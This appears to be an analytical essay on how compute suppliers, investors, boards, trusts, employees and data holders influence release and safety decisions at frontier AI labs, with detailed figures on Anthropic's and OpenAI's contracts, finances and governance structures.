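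A supplier can also attach conditions to an AI company's growth. In April 2026 Broadcom disclosed that Anthropic would get access to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, roughly two and a half times what Anthropic is thought to have had at the end of 2025. According to Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027*, Broadcom's filing makes Anthropic's use of this capacity depend on its continued commercial performance. The condition does not mention safety, but if Anthropic held back a model for long enough to lose sales, it might also put its access to this capacity at risk.

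A cloud provider does not usually decide what a lab trains or when the lab releases a model, unless the provider also has rights as an investor. Long contracts limit its influence further. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute for several years at a time, so a provider that changed its mind partway through would normally have to break the agreement. A provider has the most leverage when a lab wants to renew or expand its contract, especially if chips are scarce. They were scarce in 2026, when rental prices rose by about 30%, and Epoch thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

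Some customers are also too big for a cloud provider to drop. Amazon's Project Rainier site in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium chips at the end of 2025, and Amazon is widely reported to have built it for Anthropic. Epoch's figures suggest that Anthropic may have been using more than half of the Trainium2 chips Amazon had deployed. Other customers mostly prefer Nvidia's chips, so Amazon would have had trouble renting that capacity to anyone else.

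An AI company may rent computing power from a direct competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. This gives Elon Musk's company an ability to cut off service similar to the one it had over Ukraine's Starlink connection. Anthropic is in a much better position than Ukraine was, because most of its computing power comes from other suppliers. The deal also suggests that rental income can matter more to a supplier than winning the AI race, since xAI could have used those chips to train its own models.

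Labs can reduce their dependence in several ways. OpenAI has signed with Google and Amazon in addition to its three main providers, and Anthropic has added CoreWeave and xAI. A lab with several suppliers can threaten to move its next contract. Moving existing work is harder because software written for one kind of chip may need changes to run well on another. Labs are also beginning to get their own hardware. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first chip. Broadcom is also working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028.

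These changes reduce labs' dependence on the companies that rent them computing power more than their dependence on companies further up the supply chain. A lab that designs its own chip still needs Broadcom, or a similar firm, to turn the design into a product, and then needs production capacity at a chip factory. Growth will increase that dependence. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their use every year while the world total triples, which would give them about 80% within five years. Long before then, they could no longer grow mainly by outbidding other users, and their pace of growth would depend on how many chips TSMC and the memory makers can produce.

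## How investment turns into influence

Growing that fast also takes more money than a lab's customers have so far paid it. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, while a single funding round in late May brought in $65 billion, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). People who provide sums like that want something in return, and what they get depends largely on the kind of funding.

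### What each kind of money buys

The table shows the usual terms, although individual deals vary a good deal.

| Source | Usual rights | Way out | Whose money it finally is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hyperscaler's own cash | Its managers decide and its board approves | Spend less next year | The hyperscaler's shareholders |
| Venture funds | Preferred shares, sometimes a board seat, vetoes over matters such as a sale of the company | A sale or a stock-market listing | Pension funds, university endowments, rich families |
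| Sovereign wealth funds | Much the same, often without a board seat | The same, with less hurry | A state |
| Bonds and private credit | Interest, repayment by a fixed date, often a claim on assets | Repayment, or selling the debt | Savers, pensioners and insurance customers |
| Public shareholders | Published accounts, and votes if the shares carry them | Selling on any trading day | Households, directly or through funds |

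Venture investors normally lose their special rights when a company goes public, because their preferred shares turn into ordinary ones. Until then, their best chance to ask for something is when the company needs another funding round. Some investors start by lending money in return for notes that they can later exchange for shares. Such notes account for most of the $80 billion loss that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026. As the company's value rose, the notes became worth more to their holders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss to the company. Tully calculates that Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.62 billion excluding this loss and some other non-cash items.

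Sovereign wealth funds invest on behalf of a state. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined OpenAI's funding round of October 2024 and Anthropic's of February 2026, and is a founding backer of Stargate. The Qatar Investment Authority invested in xAI in 2024 and in Anthropic in September 2025. These are minority holdings, so neither fund can tell a lab what to do. But in a memo to Anthropic's staff that Wired obtained in July 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that an investor can still gain soft power, because the prospect of money in future rounds makes its other requests harder to refuse. He favoured taking the money anyway and refusing any such requests. The Gulf states are monarchies, so their citizens, whose wealth the funds invest, have very little say in how the funds use their influence.

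### The hyperscalers' cash

The largest sums come from four companies that mostly spend their own money. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the figures that the four reported for the third quarter of 2026 and their forecasts for the year. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives Microsoft's quarterly figure.

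| Company | Third quarter of 2026 ($ billion) | Forecast for 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | about 220 |
| Google | 51.4 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210.2 | 720–740 |

The year's total spending is nearly three times that of two years earlier (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Executives at several of the companies have said they will spend even more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the combined total will probably reach a trillion dollars. These decisions steer AI slowly, by determining how much compute will exist in a few years.

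A company that pays for its data centres out of profits doesn't need outside funders to approve them. The four companies are becoming less able to pay this way. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The four have large reserves and can borrow cheaply, but if their spending keeps growing this fast, they will depend more on lenders.

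Meta has already agreed to pay 20% of the cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion, leaving others to provide about $33 billion. Meta will then rent the sites, one from 2028 and the other from 2029. Labs make similar arrangements. In June 2026 Apollo, Blackstone and Broadcom set up a financing platform that sought about $35 billion to give Anthropic more than a gigawatt of computing capacity (Tech Times, *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal*, 2026). On the same day Amodei renewed his argument that governments should be able to block AI systems too dangerous to build.

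Lenders earn only their interest even if a new model succeeds, so they have less reason than shareholders to want a lab to gamble. But they need the lab's rent to arrive every month, and a lab that stopped selling for safety reasons would worry them as much as one that stopped because its product was bad. Some of the money in private credit comes from insurers, so a person saving for retirement may depend on a lab's sales without having heard of the loan.

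Shareholders in the listed companies can sell their shares. On 29 October 2026, selling cut the value of Alphabet, Google's parent, by about $500 billion. The shares fell almost 13% after the company missed forecasts for revenue and earnings, on what Chittum calls the worst trading day in its history. Amazon's shares fell by about 7% after its own results, while Microsoft's rose by about 4%. A fall like Alphabet's can frighten a board, but it is an imprecise way to tell the board what to do. Investors were worried about slower growth in Google's search business as well as the cost of AI, and the share price does not show how much each mattered. If they did object to the spending, they were pushing for a slower build-out, whereas people usually fear that shareholders will push for a faster one.

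### Investors who are also suppliers and rivals

Cloud companies that invest in a lab often get much of the money back when the lab buys their services. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies received shares or a claim on revenue, and in some cases exclusive rights or a right to be consulted. The deals required the labs to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The staff thought the deals could make it harder for other developers to obtain chips and engineers, and more expensive for the labs to switch suppliers. They also noted that a cloud company could learn technical and commercial secrets from a lab that competes with it.

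In April 2026, Amazon offered to invest up to $25 billion in new Anthropic equity, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion, at least four times as much, on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to the investment firm inter.capital. Anthropic gets computing power that it needs and sells to paying customers, so the deal is less circular than it sounds. But Amazon now depends on Anthropic's growth for both the return on its investment and some of its cloud revenue.

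OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are also very large. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites leaked accounts suggesting that OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion and that close to half went to Microsoft. That would be more in one year than the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had by then committed to invest since 2019, although Microsoft has to pay for the data centres out of it. In October 2025 the two companies rewrote their agreement. Microsoft got about 27% of OpenAI, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. In return for that order, Microsoft gave up one of its best means of control, the right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, which left OpenAI free to sign with Microsoft's competitors.

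Anthropic's backers have even less formal power. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes a class of nonvoting shares whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". These shares generally gain votes only when a partner sells them to an unconnected buyer. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Amazon's stock is nonvoting. Amazon therefore can't vote to speed up a release and has to rely on its contracts.

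Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that those contracts require Anthropic to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the cloud capacity. The money is due only as the companies deliver that capacity.

Google's position is the oddest because it is Anthropic's investor, supplier and rival. If Anthropic held a model back, it would still pay Google for computing, and Google's Gemini models might gain some of the customers, but Google's stake in Anthropic would lose value. It is hard to say which effect would be larger. An investor that is also a rival may care less about a lab's speed than one that doesn't compete with it, but that would do little to reassure anyone worried that the same company can see the lab's order book.

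SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has more leverage over Anthropic because it can end their contracts. Either side can end the contracts for the Colossus sites on 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The two current agreements will be worth about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything. SpaceX could give notice on the first from January 2027, perhaps before Anthropic's replacement capacity is ready, because some of that capacity still depends on suppliers finding finance, buildings or permits. Anthropic also benefits from the notice terms, because it could end these payments within months if it chose to slow down.

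### What a six-month delay would cost

Anthropic's accounts give a rough measure of the pressure on the company to release. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the amended prospectus of 10 November 2026 lists $900.9 billion in obligations to buy and lease, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months from the end of September. Earlier reports gave lower totals, partly because some left out leases and they used the first version of the filing. Some of the commitments are less firm than others. The amendment of 2 November listed $213.8 billion in arrangements that either depend on the supplier's circumstances or allow termination.

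Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It has begun offering discounts to customers who sign for several years.

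Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready and holds it back for six months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a close reading of the prospectus. If the $70.7 billion falls due evenly, Anthropic would owe about $35.4 billion over those six months. In the table below, all growth rates except the 45% are assumptions, and the last column leaves out salaries and other costs.

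| What happens | Revenue over six months ($ billion) | Left after commitments ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Release on time, revenue grows 45% a quarter | 59.7 | 24.3 |
| Release on time, revenue grows 20% a quarter | 44.4 | 9.0 |
| Delay, revenue stays level | 33.6 | −1.8 |
| Delay, revenue shrinks 10% a quarter | 28.7 | −6.6 |

Compared with 20% growth, the delay costs about $11 billion in sales if existing customers stay, and nearly $16 billion if some leave. The computing bill is the same in every row. Anthropic could use the idle chips for research or to serve its older models more cheaply, but it could not return most of them.

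But Anthropic could afford the loss from a single delay of this length without coming close to default. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) records that it held $112 billion in cash and $19 billion in short-term investments at the end of June (Tully puts the total at $122 billion), and that it earned $1.1 billion in interest in six months. The shortfall in the worst row is about 5% of these holdings, and the company has since sold shares.

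The delay would cost shareholders several times the missing sales. Suppose it pushes all of Anthropic's future profits back by six months and changes nothing else. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a company worth $1.5 trillion would then be worth 1.5/1.1^0.5, or about $1.43 trillion, a loss of $70 billion. If a rival also took a tenth of Anthropic's future business for good, that would cost roughly another $140 billion. This second loss disappears if the rivals wait too, so the race is again a prisoner's dilemma.

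The pressure also lasts beyond six months. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its obligations before the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $67 billion a year, so it needs about 60% more just to cover these commitments. Investors expect much more. PitchBook (2026), which tracks private investment, calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion already assumed 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion, five to seven times the current rate.

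Financial pressure can affect a lab's release decisions even if nobody orders a release. Executives can read the same accounts as their investors, and they know what a slow year would do to the share price and the next contract. Broadcom's condition that Anthropic keep performing commercially adds to this pressure. But Anthropic's own managers signed the contracts, and they could have signed smaller ones. They chose to buy ahead of demand because a lab that runs short of chips also loses customers. Decisions made in 2026 therefore narrow what the company can comfortably do about safety in 2028, and the people who will live with the models had no part in those decisions.

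Mowshowitz finds signs of this in the prospectus. In his reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI develop better AI, and the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic would accept outside evaluators even if its rivals did not, but it wanted other measures to slow development only if they covered the whole industry.

### Safety warnings and willing buyers

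Two events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that investors allow labs more freedom than this arithmetic implies. In September, Altman said in an interview that OpenAI would not go public that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said the company first had work to do on safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), and on how the industry and governments could work together. Fears of an AI catastrophe had risen sharply in the preceding days (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

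OpenAI had already filed confidentially to sell shares, so some of its backers were presumably looking forward to cashing in. They had to wait, which is evidence that they do not run the company. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a costly safety measure, because postponing the sale did not delay any model. The postponement also spared OpenAI from publishing its accounts, and a company with purely commercial reasons for waiting might well have given the same explanation.

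Investors bought shares in Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) even though its prospectus warned that the company's technology might carry existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. Anthropic set the price at $83 a share, above the range it had first proposed, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

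Other published valuations refer to different moments. Tully's figure of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion was a forecast from October. The company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on 19 November, its first day of trading, when the shares reached $114.99. They closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. Between the day's high and the close, the company lost around $300 billion in value, more than the estimated cost of a six-month delay. Investors in a company this hard to value might not punish a delay as severely as executives fear.

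The warning itself proves little. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, and thinks it played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Companies also list risks to protect themselves from lawsuits. Even a blunt warning might not lower the share price, because no investment pays out if AI kills everyone, so an investor who thinks that could happen gains nothing by holding another share. A promise to give up a tenth of revenue for safety would have been a much better test of the buyers.

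The prospectus is still the fullest account of itself that any independent frontier lab has had to give, but it is written for investors. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. Chakravorti traces prospectuses to the railway manias and proposes that AI companies publish a second one for the public. In Grant and Keohane's terms, securities law serves the delegation model, because it makes a company explain itself to those who fund it. Other people affected by the product can only read what the company wrote for investors.

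Members of the public could at least become investors. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for individuals. Each of those shares carries one vote, but a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The new owners can therefore sell if they dislike a decision, but they can do very little to change it.

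## Who can overrule a lab's chief executive

Shareholders rarely dismiss a chief executive themselves. They elect the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. Overruling the head of a lab therefore requires a majority on the board or the power to replace its members. The last column of the table lists only officials with a standing role in a lab's governance, since ordinary regulators and courts can act against any of the five labs.

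| Lab | Who elects the board | Who can dismiss the chief executive | What the directors owe | Official with a special role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The board, which the Foundation can replace | On safety, the mission alone; otherwise a balance of interests | Attorneys general of Delaware and California |
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' votes normally decide the other three | The board | A balance of shareholders' money, the people affected and a public purpose | None |
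| Google DeepMind | Shareholders of Alphabet, its parent; two founders hold just over half the votes | Alphabet's management | Loyalty to Alphabet and its shareholders | None |
| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Formally the board, in practice only Zuckerberg | Loyalty to Meta and its shareholders | None |
| xAI | Shareholders of SpaceX, its parent; Elon Musk holds most of the votes | Formally SpaceX's board, in practice only Musk | Loyalty to SpaceX and its shareholders | None |

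Zuckerberg and Musk can each outvote all other shareholders in the company they run, so a board that dismissed either of them would probably not last long. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is much easier to overrule because he runs a division. Alphabet's chief executive can reverse his decisions without asking a board. The chief executive in turn answers to Alphabet's shareholders, above all its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold a majority of the votes.

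OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' financial interests.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. It does this through five classes of shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

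| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide | No |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
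| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

If outside shareholders proposed that Anthropic publish all its safety tests before each release, the founders could defeat the proposal with their single share, which carries 50.1% of the votes. The seven founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.68 billion together. At the offering price of $83, a company worth $1.5 trillion has about 18 billion shares, so the founders hold at least 9% of Class A if they have not sold any. Those shares add between four and five percentage points, so the proposal would fail by about 55 to 45 even if every other shareholder supported it. Selling more shares to the public would not end the founders' majority, because new shares only divide the same 49.9% of the votes among more people.

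Outside shareholders matter when the founders disagree. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the controlling vote. If no majority forms, the founders' 50.1% of the vote splits in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the ordinary shareholders in effect decide. With seven founders, a deadlock requires an abstention, but if one leaves, the other six could tie. The special share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. Until then, two of three remaining founders could outvote every other investor. According to Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, Mann has no part in this vote, though he is often called a co-founder and Anthropic says it is "still fair" to call him one.

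Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. At $83 a share, each would still have about $4 billion. The special share lets them do this without losing control. Owning fewer shares should make them less inclined to chase profit at the expense of safety, but it also means they lose less money if they run the company badly.

Shareholders can sell their shares or sue. Delaware law lets holders of $2 million worth of shares in a listed public benefit corporation, about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offering price, ask a court to enforce the directors' duty to balance competing interests. But judges give a lot of latitude to directors who are informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision a sensible person could defend. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) likewise concludes that the prospectus gives the company "wiggle room". People who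 own no shares cannot bring this kind of case, even if the company's conduct affects them directly.

Investors have accepted similar terms elsewhere. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with such structures have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. These returns help explain why buyers do not insist on votes, though they do not show that the structure makes companies more responsible.

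The founders' 50.1% does not let them choose the four directors whom the Trust elects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the board selects and oversees the chief executive. The Trust's four directors can outvote the other three, so they could dismiss Dario Amodei against the founders' wishes.

The Trust has not always filled all the seats that give it a majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, it had three directors on the board and one empty seat in early October 2026, before the share sale. The seat had been empty since May. The other three directors were Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and an investors' representative. As chief executive, Amodei could break ties except where he had a conflict of interest. He presumably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a three-three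 vote would have left him in the job anyway.

The founders can also overrule the Trust if they have the employees on their side, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the Trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. The new structure makes it much harder for outside investors to do this on their own, which protects the Trust from people who want faster profits, but not from the executives it is supposed to supervise.

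Those executives also helped choose the first trustees, and trustees now elect their own successors. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The four trustees in October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They are distinguished and probably hard to bully, but none made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

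The Trust also does not decide about particular models. Under the prospectus, it has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Trustees who objected to a release would therefore have to work through their directors, who could threaten Amodei's job but might hesitate to do so over a single model. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would still hold after the company missed a revenue target.

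### OpenAI's foundation and two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. By 2024 it also had a very large business, and proposed a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's oversight of that business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed it to change the plan. In October 2025 they accepted a version in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of a public benefit corporation.

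The Foundation received about 26% of the company, but it controls the company through special Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint directors. It could therefore sell its whole 26% stake and still choose the board, as Bracy (2026) observes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. (Anthropic also has Class N shares, but those normally have no votes.)

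The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the main conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even of a model that meets the company's own risk limits.
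- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and see its papers.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights for its special shares.

The first condition is stricter than Anthropic's rule, which requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public purpose even on safety issues. But the condition depends on directors recognising a safety issue. If they treat a release mainly as a business decision, the ordinary balance applies.

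Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can then use its veto, but it has to learn enough in time to override a decision Altman may already have made.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can check on all this. California's meets senior managers every quarter and members of the Foundation's board twice a year, and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study major transactions. The memorandum does not let him veto a release or dismiss anyone, but he can take a dispute to court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his consent. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". Both officials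 are elected, so OpenAI comes closer to political accountability than any other lab in the table. But only voters in those two states can remove them, and most probably choose an attorney general for reasons unrelated to AI.

Critics doubt that the Foundation will use its powers. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, and Altman was on both when the restructuring took effect. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies charities, thinks the settlement is better than the earlier proposals, but told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, worries in *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* that nearly identical boards weaken the power to dismiss directors, since those who hold it would be using it on themselves. KPBS (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond when the news site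 CalMatters asked how it would keep the Foundation independent.

OpenAI has made some effort to separate the Foundation's board from the company's. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. But the Foundation's wealth is invested in the company it oversees. At the end of 2025, it held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). If the Foundation's safety committee stopped a major release, the charity could easily lose billions of dollars.

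### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had already used its strongest power once, when it dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. It did not need permission from Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in the company but had no vote on the board.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave. Many also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they had been expecting to sell shares at a high price. Microsoft offered the employees jobs, and other investors pressed for Altman's return. Four days after his dismissal, Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

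Nobody had disputed the board's legal right to dismiss him, but the board could not make employees work for his successor. Microsoft already supplied the lab's computing power and could hire its staff, so it could have rebuilt much of the lab itself, leaving the nonprofit with authority over a company that had almost no employees.

A lab's board might still be able to remove its chief executive if it could show its evidence and had a respected successor ready. In this case, the directors gave staff few reasons and had not won over the people whose support they needed. The episode was also an imperfect test of safety oversight because, as Stokel-Walker notes, an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal.

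The consumer advocate Robert Weissman calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The board did impose a decision in 2023, but it lasted only four days, so the example mostly supports him. The affair also started the company's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The 2025 conditions give the Foundation firmer legal rights than the old board had, but they don't stop staff from leaving.

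### Staff who want to slow down

In 2023 employees used their power to rescue a chief executive, but restraining one is harder. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers did not threaten their employers, which was sensible if the labs are caught in a prisoner's dilemma, because staff who forced their own lab to slow down would mostly be helping its rivals.

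Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him (Axios, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). The letter may have encouraged them, but it is just as possible that they already wanted industry-wide rules.

Employees also give up much less by signing a letter than by resigning. OpenAI's staff won in 2023 because almost all of them were ready to leave at once and had somewhere to go. A protest over safety would probably divide the staff, and those who left might end up at a less careful lab. Many would also give up unvested shares. Still, labs compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, so a few dozen resignations from the right team could delay a model more effectively than a letter with a thousand signatures.

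Anthropic's employees have more formal power through their Class E shares. They can vote these shares only on limited matters, but the founders need those votes to overrule the Trust. Employees could therefore protect the Trust by siding with it in a dispute, or help overrule it if they were as loyal to the founders as OpenAI's employees were to Altman.

### Promises a lab makes to itself

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Because the commitments were voluntary, no public authority could enforce them, and the company didn't need government permission to withdraw them.

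On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading publicly, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

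Amodei made the company's case at the Nasdaq the next morning. He said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, and that AI would go far better with such an obsession than without it, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The critics could accept this account of the company's motives and still keep their complaint. Their charge about racing fits the business plan that Mowshowitz found in the prospectus. But a signature from someone who wants faster development is weak evidence that Anthropic is unusually dangerous, because that person may mainly object to the company's calls for regulation.

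On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, until January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve security and alignment, and he said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger ones.

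A month earlier, the prospectus had suggested that Anthropic would slow down only alongside its rivals, so this was a real change. It is also some evidence against the view that competition leaves nobody free to act, but a six-week training delay is a mild test of that view because the company can still sell its existing models and continue smaller-scale research. The pause on releases could cost the company more, since it has no fixed end and may stop it from selling finished products.

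The six-week delay will probably do little to slow AI as a whole. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, modelled its effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7% of its length. The estimate covers only timing, and Anthropic might still use the extra weeks to make its own model safer.

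Amodei could decide to wait because nobody with power over him objected, and he could reverse that decision just as easily. Outside shareholders could not have forced him to wait, and no official had the authority to question him if he had not. He has since proposed a law that would impose waiting periods on every frontier lab, including his own.

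## Data, users and channels of distribution

The people who run a lab have more power when others cannot easily do without its products. Some of that dependence comes from data that competitors cannot get, and some comes from having an assistant built into phones or office programs. The dependence grows once organisations build their own work on a model.

### Data and who can withhold it

Labs train models on the open web, on archives they license, and on what users type if the terms of service allow it. A website's owner can block crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, but one site's refusal rarely matters to a lab that can read millions of others. Owners of large collections that are hard to replace have more bargaining power. News Corp and Reddit, for example, have sold OpenAI access to their material.

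Wikipedia is also hard to replace, but it gives its articles away. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) cites the Wikimedia Foundation's finding that human page views fell while AI crawlers' use of bandwidth rose by 50%. People who get an answer from an assistant have less reason to visit, though the finding doesn't prove that AI caused the fall. If fewer people visit, fewer will correct articles or donate, and the articles that labs use for free will get worse.

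Google's records of how people search are much harder to copy than web pages. A search engine records which results people click and how long they stay on the results page, and uses this data to improve its rankings. Better results attract more users, who bring more data and more advertising revenue. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), which draws on a trial court's findings. An AI assistant also needs a search engine to answer questions about current events. Google can connect its Gemini models to its own search engine, while a lab without one must build one or buy results elsewhere.

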